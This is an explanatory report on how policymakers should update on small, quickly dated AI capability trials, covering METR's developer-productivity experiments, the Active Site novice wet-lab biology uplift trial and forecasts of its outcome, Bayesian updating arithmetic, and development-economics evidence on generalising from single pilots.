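# How policymakers should update on small, quickly dated AI capability trials

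## What AI capability trials measure and how a result should change a belief

An AI capability trial measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with it, under set conditions. Governments use these trials to judge how useful a model would be and how dangerous it might be if misused. Most trials are small, since people are expensive to recruit and supervise, and most cover only a few tasks. AI companies release new models every few months, so the tested model is often out of date by the time the results appear. Researchers disagree about how much such results should change officials' beliefs and what officials should then do.

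An official who must advise ministers on how much AI speeds up skilled programming could look at a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI (mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet) on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although economists had predicted that it would cut the time per task by 39% and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

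METR began another trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but warned readers not to rely on either estimate. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were withholding tasks they did not want to do without it.

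So at the end of 2026 the official has a measured slowdown from one generation of tools and an unclear speed-up from the next, and AI companies have since replaced both. Newer trials do not settle the matter. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The trial was a pilot on a single task, no group worked without AI, and Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2.

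### Benchmarks, uplift trials and workplace pilots

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually without human users. It is cheap to rerun whenever a new model appears, and the score shows how well the model does on those questions compared with other models or with experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), recounts that figure and says nobody knew whether a novice with such a model could do the lab work. Models with high scores can also do disappointing work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models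 at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

An uplift trial compares people who have an AI system with people who have a weaker one or none. It measures how much access to a particular model changes what a particular group of people achieve at a particular task. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran such a trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model the engineering of a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The main result, given by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, is that 5.2% of the people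 with LLMs completed all three core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running.

Novices gained far more from LLMs on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), LLM access raised their accuracy on written questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%.

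In a workplace pilot, an organisation gives a tool to its staff and observes the results. Officials can learn whether people use the tool, whether they like it and whether it seems to save them time in an ordinary week. The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran one in the last three months of 2024, with 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. It published the results the following August in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Most users saved some time, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), but the evaluators found no evidence of better productivity. The Government Digital Service ran a much larger experiment over the same months, with more than 20,000 civil servants. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* put the time saved at 26 minutes per person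 per day.

Pilots like these rarely include a clean comparison. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reported that about 70% of the trade department's licences went to volunteers, who presumably expected to like the tool. The evaluators also relied partly on diaries and interviews, and people can badly misjudge how long their own work takes. Even after finishing METR's early-2025 trial, the developers mistakenly believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Measuring that someone saved half an hour also doesn't show what they did with it. For charities' AI tools, The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* treats whether a product supports its users' thoughts and actions as a separate level of evaluation from whether access to it improves their lives.

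### Randomisation, chance and validity

When staff volunteer to use an AI tool, the volunteers may be keener or more able than their colleagues and might have done better without it. A randomised controlled trial (RCT) avoids this problem by assigning people or tasks to conditions by chance. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) explains to departments that chance assignment produces groups that are alike on average in everything except the tool, so evaluators can attribute a difference in outcomes to the tool. The guidance also asks evaluators to describe exactly what the comparison group had, which is harder than it sounds. METR's developers, for example, could still use search engines in the no-AI condition, some of which run on AI.

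Internal validity is the degree to which the difference a study measures was caused by the AI. Randomisation helps but does not guarantee it, because people in the no-AI group may use AI anyway, or a company may update its model halfway through. In METR's late-2025 trial, one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition.

External validity is how far a result holds for people, places, tasks and times other than those studied. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials and discussed 16 of their studies, which had a median of 110 participants. They describe the typical estimate as applying to one model, one population, one task and one moment, while its readers usually want to know about something broader and later. Even a perfectly run trial is limited in this way.

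Chance also affects a trial's result, and METR would have got a somewhat different number from a different random assignment. A confidence interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with a trial's data, allowing for chance. For the early-2025 trial it ran from 2% slower to 39% slower, so the data fit anything from a barely noticeable slowdown to a severe one. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the standard error here is roughly 9 percentage points. Halving it takes about four times as many independent observations. A confidence interval allows only for chance, so the one for the late-2025 trial doesn't account for the developers who stayed away.

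Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a human protein. Within two attempts, four of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded, as did three of the five with the internet alone. If the true success rates were 80% and 60%, a rerun with another ten people would show a statistically significant difference only about 3% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, the usual one for such small counts). Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study lacked the power for significant results and present it as a pilot.

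A null result is a trial with no statistically clear difference between its conditions, which does not by itself prove that there is no difference. Active Site's headline comparison was a null result. Given the size of the two groups, the true effect of LLMs on finishing all three tasks could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. That counts against a benefit as large as the one expected before the trial, when the median forecasts were 12% success without LLMs and 27% with them. But a small benefit is still plausible, so an official who concludes from this trial that AI does not help has misread it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports an estimate pooled from several tasks, a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 (LLMs as a hindrance) to 2.62.

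*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests guarding against overreach by stating a trial's finding in one sentence that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the estimate with its interval, the comparison and the period. For METR's early-2025 trial, that sentence would be: among 16 experienced developers on mature open-source projects, permission to use AI tools lengthened tasks by 19% (interval 2% to 39%) compared with working without them, between February and June 2025. An official who wants to claim more than that needs further evidence.

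### The basic updating rule

Officials rarely come to a trial with no opinion. The prior is what one believes, with what certainty, before seeing a result, and the posterior is what one believes, with what certainty, afterwards. If the prior and the trial's chance error both follow a bell curve, the arithmetic is short. Let the prior have mean *m* and variance *v* (the variance is the standard deviation squared). Let the trial's result be *x*, with error variance *s*², the square of its standard error. Then

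$$\text{posterior mean} = m + \frac{v}{v+s^2}\,(x-m)$$

The belief moves a fraction *v*/(*v* + *s*²) of the way from the prior to the result. This fraction comes from weighting the prior and the result each by the inverse of its variance, so the less precise of the two counts for less.

Suppose an official's best guess is that an AI tool adds nothing to a team's success rate, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A trial then shows a gain of 20 points. If the trial's standard error is 10 points, *v* and *s*² are both 100, the fraction is one half, and the best guess moves to 10 points. If the standard error is 5 points, *s*² is 25, the fraction is 100/125 or 0.8, and the best guess moves to 16. The official also becomes more certain, with the standard deviation falling to about 7 after the noisier trial or about 4.5 after the more precise one. A colleague who correctly applies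 the same rule, but was surer from the start that the tool adds nothing, with a standard deviation of 5, would move only to 4 after the noisier trial.

All of this assumes that the trial measured exactly what the official cares about and that chance was the only source of error. People argue over that assumption, and hardly ever over the algebra.

METR's trials show what can go wrong. An official might start from the machine-learning experts' forecast of 38% less time with AI, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The early-2025 result moves that estimate to about 9% *more* time. If the official then treats the returning developers' 18% saving in the late-2025 trial as another measurement of the same quantity, the estimate moves to almost exactly zero. But the tools had changed between the trials, so the official is now fairly confident in an average that may be wrong for both the old tools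 and the new ones. The rule can be extended with a term for change over time, but the official then has to guess how large the change was.

Active Site's result is becoming outdated in a similar way. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A 2026 model recommended the right ones.

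A trial's task can also be a poor match for the policy question, even when the result is current. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people, a mix of experts in biosecurity or virology and forecasters with strong track records. Respondents predicted Active Site's result and estimated the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Before learning the result, they expected 27% of novices with LLMs to succeed in 2025. Afterward, they expected 7% to succeed if someone repeated the study in 2026 with newer models. Their estimates of outbreak risk changed much less. The median went from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered the follow-up survey kept the same estimate. That seems reasonable, since an outbreak depends on much more than whether beginners can finish three laboratory tasks in eight weeks.

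### From belief to decision

Two officials can hold the same posterior and still act differently, because their mistakes would have different consequences. An official who thinks a piece of office software probably saves a few minutes a day can buy licences for a year and cancel them if it doesn't. An official worried about biological weapons may want to act on quite a small probability, because nobody can take back a model's weights (the files that let anyone run it) once they are released. The decision threshold is how probable a harm must be before an official acts, and no trial can determine it.

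Several kinds of government office use AI capability trials. Safety institutes look to uplift trials for signs that a model could help people cause harm. Regulators read about the same trials in developers' reports, which can lack basic details. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that it is often hard to tell from these reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Departments run pilots before they buy AI tools for their staff. Laws are also adding to the evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones), while New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 call for public reporting of safety evaluations. Academic trials are becoming more common too. In education alone, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies in November, up from 20 in its March review.

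Officials who ask what to make of a small trial on a replaced model will hear four views:

- A careful trial should change policy beliefs even if it is small, especially when it contradicts what most experts predicted, as the METR essay on the Active Site trial argues.
- Officials should discount any single pilot, because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has it, one study is informative about one configuration of people, task and model.
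- Results expire with the model tested. The Center for Global Development points out that an RCT can take two years or more, by which time the model may no longer be available at all.
- Governments and companies should act before the trial evidence arrives, since safeguards take months to build and need to be ready when a trial shows the need for them.

Some people combine these positions. The METR essay that calls for trials to change minds also urges AI companies to start work on their safeguards without waiting for a trial.

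## The case for letting a careful small trial change policy beliefs

People who run small trials usually defend them by pointing out how little evidence existed before. In early 2025, officials worried about AI and biological weapons had benchmark scores, arguments about how hard laboratory work is, and a few hands-on studies that were very short or had at most ten participants. Experts disagreed even about what a beginner could do in a laboratory without AI. Under the basic updating rule, an official who starts out very unsure should give even a fairly noisy trial most of the weight. The first trial on a question can therefore change beliefs a lot, where a twentieth might hardly change them, provided its organisers run it carefully enough for both sides to trust it.

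### The Active Site trial

Active Site's laboratory trial is the best example of such a first measurement. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 with 153 people from around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to an LLM group and 76 to an Internet-only group. The LLM group had the internet and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. For the Internet-only group, filters on the laptops and the network blocked every known LLM. Before the assignment, everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs.

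Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions for reaching it. The organisers chose low-risk materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The organisers preregistered the trial, recording in advance what they would measure and which comparison would count as the main one. They also blinded the assessors. Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed the arms together, so the assessors could not tell whether a sample's maker had used an LLM.

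Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the Internet-only arm (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The LLM arm did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. It also succeeded about six days sooner. It was slightly ahead on three of the other four tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. The team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gave the pooled estimate of a 1.4-fold gain and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. The team had not planned this analysis and added it because so few people had completed all three core tasks.

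Preregistration mattered a lot because the results were so mixed. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the LLM arm succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the other arm, a statistically significant difference. A team free to choose its headline result afterwards could have used real numbers to claim either that AI helps novices in the laboratory or that it doesn't. Active Site had committed in advance to the full sequence as its headline result. It made two late changes, easing the pass mark for virus production and switching to a statistical test better suited to small counts, but it made both before anyone on the analysis side knew who had used an LLM.

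The participants' opinions show that intuition would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the Internet-only arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people who had LLMs came to think them less helpful. Both arms named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, while the trial was under way, Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions. Parry and colleagues at the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of participants in each arm would finish all three core tasks. The table gives their median answers, along with the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

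| | Internet only | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected LLMs to help, and every group overestimated how many people would succeed in each arm. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, though their median is a rough figure because there were only 17 of them.

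The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show reliably which arm was better, but it is still very good evidence that mid-2025 LLMs could not bring a quarter of such novices through the sequence in eight weeks. Active Site concedes in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Two more successes would have put the LLM arm ahead, at 7.8%. But for the median forecast to come true, 21 people in that arm would have had to finish, and only four did. If the true rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280.

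The Internet-only arm was just as useful. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14% for unaided novices. The superforecasters' 8% and the full group's 12% fall within that range, but the virologists' 30% does not.

### Righetti's argument and his caveats

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote an essay for METR in February 2026 on what policymakers should take from the result. He calls it very informative for two reasons. It surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several of them lowered their estimates of risk. It also established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

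The second reason, which has received less attention but may prove more durable, is that the trial gives evidence of how often novices succeed without AI. Righetti imagines a later trial in which LLMs add 15 percentage points. If about 7% of novices succeed unaided, that gain would roughly triple the number of people who can do the work, and AI would account for most of them. If the virologists had been right about 30%, the same gain would raise the figure to 45%, and two-thirds of the people able to do the work wouldn't need AI. Officials would then have much less reason to concentrate on AI models. Before this trial, nobody could say with any confidence which baseline was closer to the truth.

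Righetti helped to run the trial and would like more of them, about two a year, so he has reason to rate it highly. He also acknowledges that it covers only one threat model (an account of who might do harm and how), in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. The trial did not test whether AI could help a team of experts design something new, and Righetti expects that kind of trial to be substantially harder to run.

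In a footnote he adds that he personally draws lessons from the result for many other threats, because models' benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together across subjects. This is the weakest step in his case, because the trial mattered largely because benchmark scores had been a bad guide to what novices would achieve. A correlation among those scores therefore gives little reason to expect the same disappointment elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats the evidence on laboratory work as mixed and cites the trial alongside the fourfold gain in accuracy that *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports for work on a computer.

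Another caveat is that a trial like this measures a model together with people's skill at using it, and many people are slow to learn. Righetti notes that 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although the models could read images and might have helped diagnose problems from photographs. He also expects other companies to take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial's data only partly support the concern about users' skill, because participants who used LLMs more heavily, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison isn't randomised, though, and people may have used the models most when they were already struggling.

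Righetti also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside them. The real effect could be larger than the measured one because the users were inexperienced and had only eight weeks. It could also be smaller, because the organisers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and provided models without the usual safety classifiers. Righetti concludes that a trial may be "first among equals" as evidence but can't be the only basis for judging risk. He still thinks this one points to a lower risk in mid-2025 than most experts had inferred from the benchmarks.

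### What the surprise was about

Much of this case rests on the result having surprised people. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that researchers often judge a new result by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what people expected beforehand. Without such a record, critics of a null result can claim to have expected it while its authors claim that nobody did.

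Recorded forecasts show how surprising a result is only if the forecasters were predicting the quantity the trial measured. That was very nearly the case here, because Parry and colleagues asked about the preregistered main outcome. The remaining differences don't explain why the forecasts were too high. Easing the pass mark for virus production could only have raised the success rates, so any forecaster who had the harder mark in mind overestimated by even more. Some forecasters may not have allowed for the team counting as failures the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. But even if all nine successes came from the 64 people in each arm with good attendance, the rates would be only about 6% and 8%.

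The match is worse for the claim that people usually carry away from the trial, which is that experts expected AI to help a great deal and were wrong. The median forecasts imply that LLMs would multiply a novice's chance of success by about 2.3. On the main outcome, the trial's confidence interval for that multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the pooled interval also reaches 2.62. Both include the forecasters' figure. The data contradict the prediction that 27% of people with LLMs would finish, and they don't contradict the prediction that LLMs would double a novice's chances. The virologists, who were so wrong about the two success rates, implied a multiple of 1.3, and the team's model puts the multiple for the core tasks at 1.32. (Dividing one median by another only approximates what a typical forecaster believed about the multiple.)

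An official judging how many novices could have done this work with the AI of 2025 should look mainly at the success rates, because even doubling a low rate leaves it low. An official who wants to apply the result to easier tasks or more capable people needs the multiple, and the trial should have changed beliefs about the multiple much less. Abadie (2020), in *Statistical Nonsignificance in Empirical Economics*, argues that failing to find an effect can be more informative than finding one, especially where few people believed that the effect was exactly zero. That describes the forecasters well. But Abadie has large datasets in mind, and this trial had so few successes that its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds was only about 36%.

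Some of the surprise was also predictable. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied all 100 projects for which researchers had collected forecasts on a public platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects, and those with expertise in the field were no more accurate. Before the Active Site trial began, an official who knew this could have expected a smaller gain than the 15 points forecast, but not zero, because the average forecast in the study was still quite a good predictor of the actual effect.

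Marking the forecast down beforehand makes little difference to the conclusion. Suppose an official expected a gain of 15 percentage points from LLMs, with a standard deviation of 10. The trial measured a loss of 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.8. The updating rule moves the official's estimate 87% of the way to that result, to a gain of less than one point with a standard deviation of about 3.6. A colleague who had already marked the forecast down to 8 points, and was just as unsure, would end up at about zero. Their final estimates are less than a point apart, although the result surprised the first official far more.

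By the same arithmetic, a trial that confirmed what everyone thought would also have been useful, though people would probably have called it uninformative. If 12% of the Internet-only arm and 27% of the LLM arm had finished, the first official's best guess would have stayed at 15 points, but the standard deviation would have fallen from 10 to about 5. Before the trial, that official could not have ruled out that LLMs did nothing for novices. Afterwards, a gain of between 5 and 25 points would have been very likely, which is a much firmer basis for requiring safeguards.

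In Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, Vivalt argues that researchers who collect forecasts first can choose the studies where opinion is most uncertain or where the results are most likely to change a policy decision.

### From novices' success to the risk of an outbreak

Officials usually need to know how likely a catastrophe is, not how many novices can finish three laboratory tasks, and forecasters' estimates of that likelihood changed only a little after the trial. Before the result, the middle half of their estimates for a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. Among those who changed their estimate afterwards, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The estimates were also closer together in the follow-up, but respondents had by then seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result,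 so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the trial.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, in which 25% of the LLM arm succeeded and 5% of the Internet-only arm did. This fivefold advantage roughly doubled their median estimate of the outbreak risk, from 0.3% to 0.7%. An official can use answers like these to judge in advance how much a trial could matter. The trial is worth running if the official would act at a risk of 0.5%, because a strongly positive result could change the decision, but probably no result from this kind of trial would be enough for an official who would act only at 5%.

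A null result can also lead people to change the wrong belief. Some took this one as proof that tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice, keeps novices from doing complicated biology whatever an AI tells them. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the participants' notebooks with their conversations with the models and found considerable evidence for the second view. In the DNA task, 56 people in the LLM arm appeared to have chosen suitable materials under the original scoring. By the new count, only 29 began their last hands-on attempt with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of those (41%) did succeed.

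The trial gives good reason to believe that few novices could finish this work in the summer of 2025, with or without an LLM, but much less reason to believe that inexperience stopped them. Official policy could go wrong if it mistakes the cause, because a barrier of practical skill might last for years, while AI companies can correct a model's bad advice in the next release. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against treating novices' inexperience as a safeguard.

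## The case for discounting any single pilot

To apply the Active Site trial's results to novices in general, officials have to assume that beginners in other laboratories would have fared much as those in Massachusetts did. Development economists have spent more than a decade testing assumptions like this one, using programmes that researchers have tried in many places, such as small loans, extra teachers, and cash for families whose children attend school. They have found that one study usually predicts the next poorly. Many of them conclude that officials should give a single pilot much less weight than its confidence interval suggests, even if its organisers made no mistakes.

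### How much results vary between studies

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* (Vivalt 2015) drew on evaluation results for 20 kinds of development programme and compared studies that had measured the same outcome of the same kind of programme. One study's estimate fell within another's confidence interval about 53% of the time. If two equally precise studies differed only by chance, that would happen about 83% of the time.

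Even the direction of an effect is hard to predict. In her slides for *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2019) put the chance of predicting it correctly from a similar study at 67%. Collins, in *Generalisability*, gives 61% for the version published the following year, compared with 50% for a coin toss. He adds that a naive prediction of the effect's size is likely to be wrong by about 249%. A few extreme cases can inflate such figures, because percentage errors become very large when the effect is close to zero. In the 2015 data, predicting a study's result from the average of all the others gave a mean error of 311% but a median error of only 52%. An official who has only one study, rather than an average of many, should expect to do worse than that median.

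Sampling error accounts for only 9% of the variation in results, according to Vivalt's slides, so bigger studies would have reduced that variation very little. Most of the rest is between-study variation, meaning differences in the true effect from one setting to another. Vivalt argues that the variance of these true effects, which statisticians write as *τ*², determines how well anyone can predict the effect of a similar programme somewhere new.

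The basic updating rule needs only one more term to take account of it. Suppose the true effects in different settings scatter around an overall average with variance *τ*², and let *m* and *v* now describe the official's prior about that average. A trial's result *x* can miss the average because of chance (variance *s*²) or because its own setting is unusual (variance *τ*²). The best guess for a setting that nobody has studied is then

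$$m + \frac{v}{v+\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m)$$

and the variance around that guess is

$$\frac{v\,(\tau^2+s^2)}{v+\tau^2+s^2}+\tau^2$$

A larger trial shrinks *s*² but does nothing to *τ*².

The official in the earlier example expected an AI tool to add nothing, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and then saw a trial with a standard error of 10 points show a gain of 20. If chance were the only source of error, the official's best guess would move to 10. If effects also vary between settings with a standard deviation of 10, the best guess for the official's own team moves only to about 7, with a standard deviation of 13. A single trial large enough to eliminate chance error would move that guess to 10 and the standard deviation to 12. Ten trials as noisy as the first, in ten randomly chosen settings and with the same average result, would do better, moving the guess to about 17 and the standard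 deviation to 11.

The official can't estimate *τ*² from a single trial, so they have to borrow a value from research on similar programmes or guess. Most people in effect guess zero, because the trial's confidence interval doesn't account for *τ*².

### Unusually favourable first sites

The calculation above also assumes that researchers pick settings at random, which they almost never do. Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015) measures the consequences in an unusually clean case, a set of 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The trials tested letters that the company Opower mails on behalf of American electricity utilities. The letters compare a household's energy use with that of its neighbours and give tips for saving energy. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101.

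The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by 1.26% at the later ones. Allcott used two standard methods to adjust the early results for differences between the households, and they predicted cuts of 1.67% and 1.92% at the later sites. The second prediction was worse than making no adjustment, partly because the later sites had more homes with electric heating, which had responded strongly in the early trials. For a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

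Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas had signed up first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and added lighter users later. Investor-owned utilities tended to wait until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less. These choices were sensible, but starting where a programme will do most good produces early results that are too good to serve as a forecast. An earlier academic experiment, which used door-hangers at about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

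Opower's later results also ranged widely, from a 0.5% energy saving at one site to 2.6% at another, even though the letters were much the same. The trials averaged about 77,000 households each, so chance can explain only about a sixth of the variation.

In a more worrying example from the 1990s, two large trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons and institutions with low death rates. The operation did well in the trials and its use nearly doubled, but Allcott cites later research showing that patients died significantly more often at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been a better choice for some of those patients.

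### A different organisation in charge

Enthusiastic organisations often back pilots, but a government department that adopts the programme has to run it with its own staff. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018). Earlier trials in several countries had found that children learn more when schools hire extra teachers on short renewable contracts. The researchers randomly assigned 192 state primary schools across all eight Kenyan provinces to three groups of 64. Schools in one group got no extra teacher. Schools in the other two each got one, with the same range of contracts in both groups, but the Ministry of Education ran the scheme in one group and the charity World Vision Kenya ran it in the other.

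World Vision's teachers raised test scores by 0.18 standard deviations, in line with the earlier trials, while the ministry's teachers had no measurable effect. Differences between the teachers themselves explained little of the gap.

Bold and colleagues attribute part of the gap to politics. Four months after the trial began, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Ministry teachers then had less reason to believe that their jobs depended on their performance. They also waited longer for their salaries, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits. The researchers are more tentative about these explanations than about the gap. Whatever the cause, a charity's pilot of a few dozen teachers would never have provoked the union, so even a carefully run one could not have uncovered the problem.

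The pattern extends beyond Kenya. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that government-run programmes in AidGrade's data had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size.

### Selective publication

Officials mostly hear about pilots that someone thought worth writing up. To see how misleading that can be, DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials from academic journals with the full trial records of two American nudge units. These units help government agencies influence people's behaviour through small measures such as simpler letters and reminders. Each trial measured how many people took a particular action, such as getting a vaccine or enrolling in a savings plan.

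| | Trials in journals | Nudge units' trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | 505,337 | over 23 million |
| Median size of a treated group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that the median test could detect with 80% power | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers were about a tenth as likely to write up and publish a trial if its result wasn't statistically significant. Correcting for this lowers the journals' average from 8.7 points to 3.9, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academic nudges more often involved personal contact or changed the choices on offer.

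Small samples make selective publication much more damaging. At the median journal test's precision, an estimate had to reach about 4.4 points to be statistically significant. A nudge that really added 1.4 points could reach that threshold only with a lot of luck, and its published effect would then be at least three times its true size. If researchers had published every result, the overestimates and underestimates would have cancelled out on average.

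Nudge practitioners seemed to know this already. Their median forecast for the nudge units' trials was 1.95 points, compared with 4.0 for academics. A gain of 1.4 points is still worth having when a better letter costs almost nothing, so the right response to the inflated results was to expect less from nudges but keep using them.

### Good evidence from the wrong place

An official may have a rigorous trial from another country and a weaker study from home. Many evidence reviews would exclude the local study because it wasn't randomised. In *Context Matters for Size*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2013) argue that reviewers often choose wrongly when they have to weigh the quality of an estimate against whether it comes from the right place.

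A simple comparison of people who are in a programme with people who aren't measures the programme's true effect plus a bias, because different sorts of people sign up. Such comparisons give very different answers in different countries. Anyone who applies one trial's result everywhere must therefore believe that the true effect is the same in every country and only the bias varies. That would be an odd coincidence, and reviewers seldom defend this assumption or even mention it.

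In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, Pritchett and Sandefur (2015) studied microcredit, migration and education and found that local non-experimental studies predicted local effects better than trials from elsewhere did. The advantage shrank as more trials accumulated. For microcredit the result was mixed, and once trials from all the countries were included, the trials predicted household consumption slightly better than the local studies did.

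Pritchett has since compared the choice to buying trousers for a group of men. Men tend to exaggerate their height, so a buyer could give every man the average size, believe each man's claim, or take an inch or two off it. The average size will fit badly if real heights vary by more than men exaggerate. Pritchett (2023), in *“Rely (only) on the Rigorous Evidence” is Bad Advice*, applies this to the pay of less-educated workers who move to the United States from 42 countries. By his estimates, moving multiplies their pay by about 5 on average, but by 12.1 for Egyptians and 1.9 for Dominicans. The standard deviation between countries is 3.3, while the average bias in the simple local comparisons is 0.84.

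This test favours Pritchett's side because it compares two numbers built from the same data, which will naturally be close. He had no trials for the 42 countries, so he calculated each "true" effect by applying a correction to the local comparison.

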